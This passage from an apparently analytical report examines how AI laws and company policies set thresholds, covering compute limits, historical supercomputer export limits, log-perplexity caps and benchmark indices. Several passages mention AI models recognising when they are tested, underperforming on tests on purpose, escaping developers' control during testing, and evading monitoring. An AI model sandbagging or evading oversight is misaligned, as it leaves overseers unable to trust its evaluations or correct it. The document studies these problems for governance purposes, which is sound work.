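Even investigators with legal powers may struggle to get full information about incidents. According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

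Models may also detect when they are being tested, or underperform on tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, even when the testers are honest.

The lack of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that gaming is rare. If companies had gamed their thresholds five times, and each case had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 59 percent.

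## Computing power as the trigger in law

The European Union and three American states use training compute to decide which models their AI laws cover. Lawmakers could therefore set a threshold without deciding which abilities were dangerous, and a developer can tell before training starts whether a law will apply. A developer also has much less freedom in reporting compute, which is mostly arithmetic, than in testing its own model, where it chooses the tests and interprets the results.

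A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁵. This is just below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the three state laws. Training the same model on 34 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold.

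The US government had regulated computing power by number before, when it limited exports of supercomputers. It had to keep changing the number.

### Supercomputer exports, 1992 to 2006

Militaries use supercomputers to design weapons, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. In the 1990s American exporters needed a licence to sell a computer abroad if its speed exceeded a limit set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This figure was based on the machine's design, so it could differ from its speed on real tasks. The table relies mainly on McLoughlin and Fergusson's chronology for Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The dates from 1999 to 2002 are announcement dates, and the limits from 1996 on are for countries such as China, Russia and India.

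| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer at the time |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and a wider range of uses |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | A study found that the government could not control sales of weaker machines |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Ordinary business computers were about to exceed the old limits |
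| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Further progress, noted in a six-monthly review |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Rapid progress in the computer industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Relatively unskilled people could reach this speed by linking uncontrolled computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Manufacturers were expected to sell servers this fast |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | MTOPS no longer separated special machines from ordinary ones |

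GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that the limit had risen almost a thousandfold in seven revisions. Most revisions responded to changes in the computer market. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999), Clinton argued that business computers had become commodities and that manufacturers would sell five million of them the next year.

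Engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. A 958-MTOPS computer was still as useful for making weapons as before, but the United States could no longer stop a foreign air force from buying that much computing power.

The government had little evidence for the exact numbers. In setting the 1996 limits, it drew on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical support for this conclusion, and that the government had not analysed the threat from selling such computers to countries of concern. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the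 military limit at 2,000, well below the level the study considered uncontrollable. In 2002 the government set the limit based on computers that were not yet widely available. It expected ten companies to offer servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors early that year, largely because the industry had told it so, but by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server.

People could also get around the limit by linking small computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. A month later, White House officials announced in *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001) that hardware controls no longer worked and that the government would concentrate on protecting specialised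 military software. That October, a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not do everything a single supercomputer could, so the announcement may have gone too far.

A 1997 law nevertheless required the president to keep a limit in MTOPS for the riskier countries. It also delayed each increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, first by six months and later by 60 days. The Clinton administration recommended repealing the law, but the House of Representatives rejected repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Officials therefore kept updating the limit, although many of them no longer had confidence in it.

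In 2006 the government changed the unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS rated cheap, widely sold machines as equal to the specialised ones that mattered for national security. The new measure counts only high-precision operations, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which are better at some important military tasks, and by 0.3 for other processors. A vector machine therefore reaches the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops at about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary machine at 2.5. The bureau also converted an anti-terrorism limit to the new unit. That limit had stayed at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel chip, while the main limit rose to 190,000.

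### The AI thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first major AI threshold based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act and three state laws followed.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change the number | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Secretary of Commerce | None before the order ended |
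| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, work to assess and reduce risks, incident reports, security | European Commission | None known |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state department from 2027 | None known |
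| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state office from 2028 | Compute figure unchanged, other tests replaced |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to New York, with the framework and yearly outside audits required from 2028 | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from a state agency from 2029 | None known |

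Unlike other compute thresholds, the executive order's lower threshold for biology depended on a judgment about which abilities are dangerous. Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than the leading language models, so a general threshold would have missed them. None of the later laws has a separate threshold for biology.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any model was publicly known to have triggered its reporting duty for general models. No known model exceeded 10²⁶ the following month, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025). By July 2026 a handful did, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ covers many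 more models, and Epoch AI had counted over 30 above it by mid-2025. These counts are estimates, because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

In the EU, exceeding 10²⁵ only creates a presumption that a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach. The state laws have no such flexibility, but they add a revenue test. All developers of a model above 10²⁶ must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and their risk assessments.

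New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. A revenue test is easy to apply, and a company can't avoid it by training more efficiently. But a company may build a dangerous model long before it has much revenue. A new company could spend billions of its investors' money on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and not have to write a safety framework, because it had sold little the year before.

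The state thresholds will also be harder to revise than the supercomputer limits were. Presidents could raise those limits themselves, subject to the waiting period, and did so repeatedly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that New York's new office can make rules under the law. But the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute, and the office's yearly reports only recommend changes to it. The European Commission can amend its own figure through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

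### How a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and less than 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3).

The assumption of threefold matters a great deal. The estimates that Anthropic used to define its threshold for automated AI research give a range of answers:

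| Assumption | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms only, 2018–2024 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Anthropic's round figure in its 2026 example | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Better algorithms and improvements after the main training, 2018–2024 | 8.4-fold | 13 months |
| AI progress at twice the normal rate, with computing power growing as before | 27-fold | 8 months |

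METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic suggests that the last row is the closest to current conditions at a leading company, but it is also the least certain. A company's discoveries reduce the computing power others need for training only once they spread or someone else makes them too, so for a developer well behind the leaders, a year or two is probably a better guess than eight months.

Anthropic estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations is overtaken within two years by one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁷. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. It also misses models that were trained with less computing power but have the abilities that originally worried lawmakers.

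Whether lawmakers should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to lower it from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ over two years to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, if the threefold assumption holds. They would have to raise it to 1.8 × 10²⁷ over the same period if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 160.

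American officials always raised the supercomputer limit, because they could not control machines sold everywhere. AI lawmakers will face similar pressure from developers of ordinary models. Raising the computing threshold is reasonable if its purpose is to find new dangers, which will probably appear first in the most advanced models. But it does not address a known danger that now takes little computing power to reproduce, so lawmakers would need a separate rule about that capability.

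### What the count leaves out

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the computing power used in the main training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The other two state laws have the same rule. Without it, a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping the main run just short of 10²⁶ operations and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

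It also causes a problem for people who adapt someone else's model. Read literally, the count includes the original training, so a company that slightly modified an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might become a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

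None of the laws counts the computing that a model uses while it works, although a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. When OpenAI's Astra spent 29 hours attacking a browser, for example, the computing for those hours did not add to its training total. The extra reasoning may decide whether an attack succeeds, but including it would barely change a count designed for training. A model with 500 billion parameters uses roughly 10¹² operations per token when answering, so a million tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁸ operations, or a hundred-millionth of the state threshold.

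Export limits had a similar problem with clusters, because officials measured one machine at a time while users combined many. AI laws measure the computing power used to train a model, but users can run thousands of copies of it together. A government could instead regulate the computing centre, as the 2023 order partly did by requiring reports on very large ones. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) mentions this kind of threshold, which covers equipment that can run models as well as train them. But a threshold for computing centres would not show which model was dangerous.

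A second way around the count is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For example, a company might train a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them generated by a teacher with 500 billion parameters.

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Writing one trillion tokens with the teacher | 10²⁴ |
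| Training the student | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Under the state laws, the student's total is probably 3 × 10²⁴. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts producing artificial training data, which brings the total to 4 × 10²⁴, still well under 10²⁵. Neither total includes the teacher's training, though much of the student's ability may come from it.

New York's law as first signed also covered a distilled model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. An amendment removed this clause. The change made the law more like California's, which helps companies that operate in both states, but the clause was the only provision in the three laws aimed directly at distillation.

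### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She considered the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Smaller models were increasingly outperforming larger ones, and developers were improving models after training in ways that used little extra compute. Nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at a given scale, so in her view lawmakers had no good reason to expect the danger to begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If lawmakers did use thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to adjust automatically and include other measures of risk.

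Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter. On average, more compute makes a model more capable. Regulators can also find out the amount early and check it against outside evidence, such as a developer's use of data centres. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look, through notices to the government, tests and risk assessments. The test results, not the compute, should determine the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same division, and treats compute as a less direct proxy for risk than capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect proxy.

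They disagree less than it seems, since all three would reject a law that required strict safeguards just because a model exceeded 10²⁶. Hooker's doubts about predicting abilities also matter less when the threshold is a filter than when it is the final decision. A filter only has to be low enough to include the dangerous models, not set exactly where danger begins. When it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some tests and paperwork, which is a much smaller burden than an export licence, so regulators can risk setting the number too low.

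A compute threshold could miss a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into improving GPT-5 after the main training run. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High for biological risk, but had not done so with GPT-4.5. Ranking the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order of risk. The EU's threshold was probably low enough to cover both, but the states' threshold might have missed GPT-5.

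This supports Hooker's view on the choice of threshold and Heim and Koessler's view on using compute as a filter. A threshold close to the compute of the leading models is likely to miss some of them, while a lower one leaves room for error. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures over time. One possible measure is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text, which reflects better training methods as well as more computing.

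### What the laws leave to companies

Once a model crosses the computing-power threshold, the EU and the states largely leave it to developers to decide which abilities are dangerous.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without saying in detail how. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code names four risks that every signatory must address:

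- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. For each of the four, a company defines its own tiers of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has already reached. But the code does not specify how capable a model must be to enter a given tier.

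The list still constrains companies. It includes cyberattacks and manipulation, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy, the list also led the company to bring manipulation back into its rules through the Frontier Governance Framework.

The state laws name fewer dangers than the EU does, leaving out manipulation, but they define the harm more exactly. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon in the first category on the EU's list, evaded its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. California and New York use the same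 figures.

These figures are far below what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense without approaching any of that framework's thresholds. This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document separate from their better-known policy.

All three state laws require a large developer to describe how it defines thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for those capabilities and how it responds. The developer sets the thresholds itself. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer would therefore have to disclose revisions like those of 2023 to 2026, but the revised framework could still be weak.

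Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. From 2028, an independent auditor will see unredacted documents and assess a large developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The audit could expose a company that skipped its own tests or ignored the results. But the law does not require the thresholds to be in the right place, so a company could faithfully apply a badly chosen threshold and still pass.

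## General ability as the trigger

A compute threshold spares lawmakers from guessing which abilities are dangerous, but it can miss models that are more capable because of better methods. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below the threshold in the three state laws. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting general ability instead. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggests measuring it by how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

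With such a limit, nobody would have to name a harm in advance or describe the ability that leads to it. The limit would also cover dangers that nobody had listed, which Mowshowitz had found missing from OpenAI's framework. But a developer can't tell from a general measure which safeguards to build. With a threshold for biological weapons, the developer knows to filter questions about viruses. A model with high general ability might be dangerous in many ways, so the developer can only stop, or monitor everything the model does.

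### Log-perplexity

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures only the result of pretraining.

To calculate it, testers take a text the model has not seen and record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They average the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverse the sign:

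log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens predicted, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. A lower score means better predictions, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The table adds invented probabilities for two models.

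| Token to predict | Model A: probability | Model A: error | Model B: probability | Model B: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Average (log-perplexity) | | 1.54 | | 1.11 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. Model A's perplexity is about 4.6, so its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Model B's is about 3.0.

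This measure has practical advantages as a trigger. Testers don't need a panel of virologists or a way around a model's refusals. They can also measure an unfinished model, so a developer could stop a training run as it approached the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that log-perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress, while many benchmarks have become obsolete as models improved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

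### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on internal code it had kept out of their training. The table gives approximate scores from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and, for GPT-4.5, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token.

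| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, compared with almost three years at the slower one. Pachocki thought that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027.

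The chart may exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that its shape was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted that this explained the acceleration but did not rule it out.

Pachocki did not know which abilities would appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expected current methods of checking models to work less well, partly because models would more often recognise that they were being tested. He made two recommendations, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The first was that developers should agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to attack one another's arguments that the models are safe, by the time anyone first uses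 them. The second was that developers should adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

Going further would require meeting a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Other limits and milestones would follow. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

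This is an if-then commitment whose safeguard doesn't exist yet. It would give every participating company a strong reason to pay for research on monitoring. But if the research failed, they would have to wait indefinitely, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause when it faced a similar prospect alone. A shared limit would spare a company from stopping while its rivals carried on, if they all joined and could check one another. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the LessWrong post, made the more basic objection that nobody knew how to get strong evidence that it was safe to resume, or was likely to find out soon.

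On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader and vaguer statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. In a commentary, Downes (2026) quotes the essay's two principles, which are that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

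Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the limit or say who would enforce it. Downes concluded that the essay amounted to saying there are no limits. That is harsh for an opening proposal, but outsiders could not prove that a company had broken this promise. The essay refers to perplexity as a measure of progress, which doesn't fit well with a limit relative to people, because a log-perplexity of 0.70 does not show how the model compares with a person at research, persuasion or anything else.

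### Different ways of dividing text

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models each have a total error of 800 on the same passage. If the first company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,300, their models score 0.80 and 0.62. A limit of 0.70 would require only the second company to stop, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

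Testers can correct for this by dividing the total error by something that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of bytes in the text. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 800 | 800 |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Error per token | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Error per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The difference matters because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim, so an uncorrected limit would be stricter for Anthropic. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They were right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim still thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should itself explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

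The same problem may affect OpenAI's own chart. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI had corrected the scores for this. If the new method produced 5 percent fewer tokens, for example, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, which would hide a real improvement of that size.

Correcting scores per byte doesn't make them comparable if companies test on different texts. OpenAI used its own code, and so did Anthropic for the curve it published with Kaplan's reply. According to oaoage, people can therefore compare how fast the two companies' scores are falling, but not the scores themselves. To apply a common limit, an outside tester would have to test every company's model on the same text, and keep that text secret or replace it regularly. The tester would also need the probabilities from each company's pretrained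 model.

### Making a model look worse

Developers normally try to lower log-perplexity. A limit based on it would give them a reason to raise it, and Stein-Perlman thought they could do so while barely harming the abilities they cared about. This is an unusual case of Goodhart's law, because a company would cheat by making its product look worse.

Because the error is logarithmic, a developer can easily raise a model's average error without making the model noticeably worse. A model that averages 0.70 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens has a total error of 700. If its developer makes it give just one of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, the error on that token rises to about 100 and the average to about 0.80, but users would hardly notice the change. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that never produces the letter Z has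 infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

An auditor could catch this crude trick by looking for a few tokens with enormous errors, or limit its effect by capping how much any one token can add to the average. It would be harder to detect a developer who left the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and taught the model that material afterwards. According to oaoage's summary of the reply, Kaplan also warns that developers can change the number through how they arrange training or format the evaluation.

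Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial on a known dataset, but thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. This seems right for honest companies, because a fixed calculation leaves them less room for convenient choices than a biology test does. A company willing to cheat could still sabotage the measure, so the limit would need inspectors with access to the model and its training records.

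### Ability added after pretraining

A limit on log-perplexity wouldn't restrict post-training, which has produced much of the progress since 2024. It also wouldn't restrict reasoning for longer before answering, because that doesn't lower log-perplexity. The table shows the ability scores that oaoage reported for four OpenAI models, on an index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
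|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. He took 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each pretrained model's log-perplexity on text more recent than its training data, correcting for differences in how the models divide text. He then fitted an equation to predict a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its log-perplexity and release date.

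Among models with the same log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight reasoning models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit on log-perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Models would still gain about 14 points in two years under the limit, about as much as the best open-weight models gained in one year without it.

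The equation fits the data well, explaining 90 percent of the variation, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov tested on web text instead of code. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's scores might have improved because its newer models train on more code. But the estimate has limits:

- It comes from only 19 models. Some checks, such as restricting the analysis to one company's models, can change the result considerably, although 52 percent stays within the margin of error of every check.
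- The release date stands in for everything that improved apart from log-perplexity, so the 6.9 points include longer reasoning as well as better post-training.
- Ivanov was unsure whether the result would apply to the leading closed models, especially once companies could no longer make progress through pretraining.

A limit would probably change the rate it was meant to leave alone. Companies would move staff and computing power from pretraining to post-training, which could push the figure above 52 percent. The figure could also fall if companies have already made the easiest gains from post-training. Kaplan worried about the shift to post-training because more reinforcement learning might be the more dangerous way to make progress. Companies could also develop better pretraining methods while the limit was in place, then improve their models suddenly when it was lifted.

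OpenAI's best answer is that Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". A second measurement could cover post-training, but the limits would then depend heavily on it, and Pachocki did not specify one.

### Indices built from benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious candidate because it scores finished models, so its scores reflect post-training. It would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, as Anthropic's index did. But it brings back the problems of ordinary tests, such as weak elicitation and sandbagging.

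The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch estimated that the best models had been gaining 16.6 points a year, so this roughly 7-point interval equals about five months of progress. If the limit had been 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis of four measures of ability, Epoch found no acceleration on the one based on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggested that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. An index made mostly of tests like this one would not have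 shown the acceleration that other indices did.

Log-perplexity and Epoch's index also give different dates for when progress sped up. The index puts it in April 2024, while OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling steeply in February 2026. Both dates make sense, because the first change came mostly from post-training and the second from pretraining. But a government that relied on only one measure would have noticed one of the changes nearly two years late.

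### Predicting a particular danger

A limit on general ability protects people only if dangerous abilities appear at roughly predictable levels of it. OpenAI's record gives mixed support for this. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, yet in that period OpenAI began to treat its models as High for biological risk. The evidence for cyberattacks is more supportive, because log-perplexity started to fall again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

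GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. A limit just below that level would therefore have let OpenAI pass its High threshold in both areas without stopping. A stricter limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not treat as High in biology.

Researchers have had some success predicting ordinary test scores. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes forecasts of how two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight standard tests, based on training runs that used less compute. On four tests the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four they were off by 6.9 points on average, partly because scores on those tests varied considerably even between successive versions of the same model.

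A 7-point error is small for planning a training run but large for a threshold. Claude Opus 4, for example, passed Anthropic's rule-in mark on a virology task by only 3 points. These forecasts were also for an easy case, because the researchers already had the tests and built all the models in a similar way, while companies looking for an unknown danger have no test scores to forecast.

Long tasks add another difficulty, since small general improvements can produce a sudden change in what a model can finish. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step:

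| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The average error per step falls smoothly, but the ability to carry out the attack goes from rare to reliable over a narrow range. Someone who knew the number of steps and the success rate at each could predict this change, but log-perplexity gives neither. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes may also need a much lower success rate per step than the table suggests.

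Pachocki's figure for mathematics is therefore hard to use as a forecast. OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76 when it learned that groundbreaking results appeared at that level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on the chart. Another company's model might reach the same level but be unable to produce such results because it lacked the same post-training, or it might produce them earlier because its post-training was better.

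The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is better understood as a reason for caution than as a prediction. If each large fall in log-perplexity has brought surprises, the next one probably will too, and developers can increase monitoring and test more widely before they reach it, even without knowing which ability will appear. But stopping at 0.70 rather than 0.72 requires a guess about how much danger lies between them, and there is no evidence to base that guess on.

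Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures and sharing the data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are still specific abilities, and Anthropic has already rewritten its threshold for automated research several times because it could not settle on a definition.

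## Design rules for thresholds that must survive surprises

No developer can list every dangerous ability in advance, but it can write its thresholds so that a mistake in the list or the tests does less damage. The failures of 2023 to 2026 suggest seven rules:

1. Define the harmful outcome, and keep the tests replaceable.
2. Put the burden on ruling danger out.
3. Set a lower level that starts preparation.
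4. Write the response before anyone needs it.
5. Add a catch-all tripwire for incidents and breaks in trend.
6. Let thresholds tighten at once, but loosen only after a delay and outside approval.
7. Let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each follow some of the first five, but none has adopted the last two.

### Outcomes and tests

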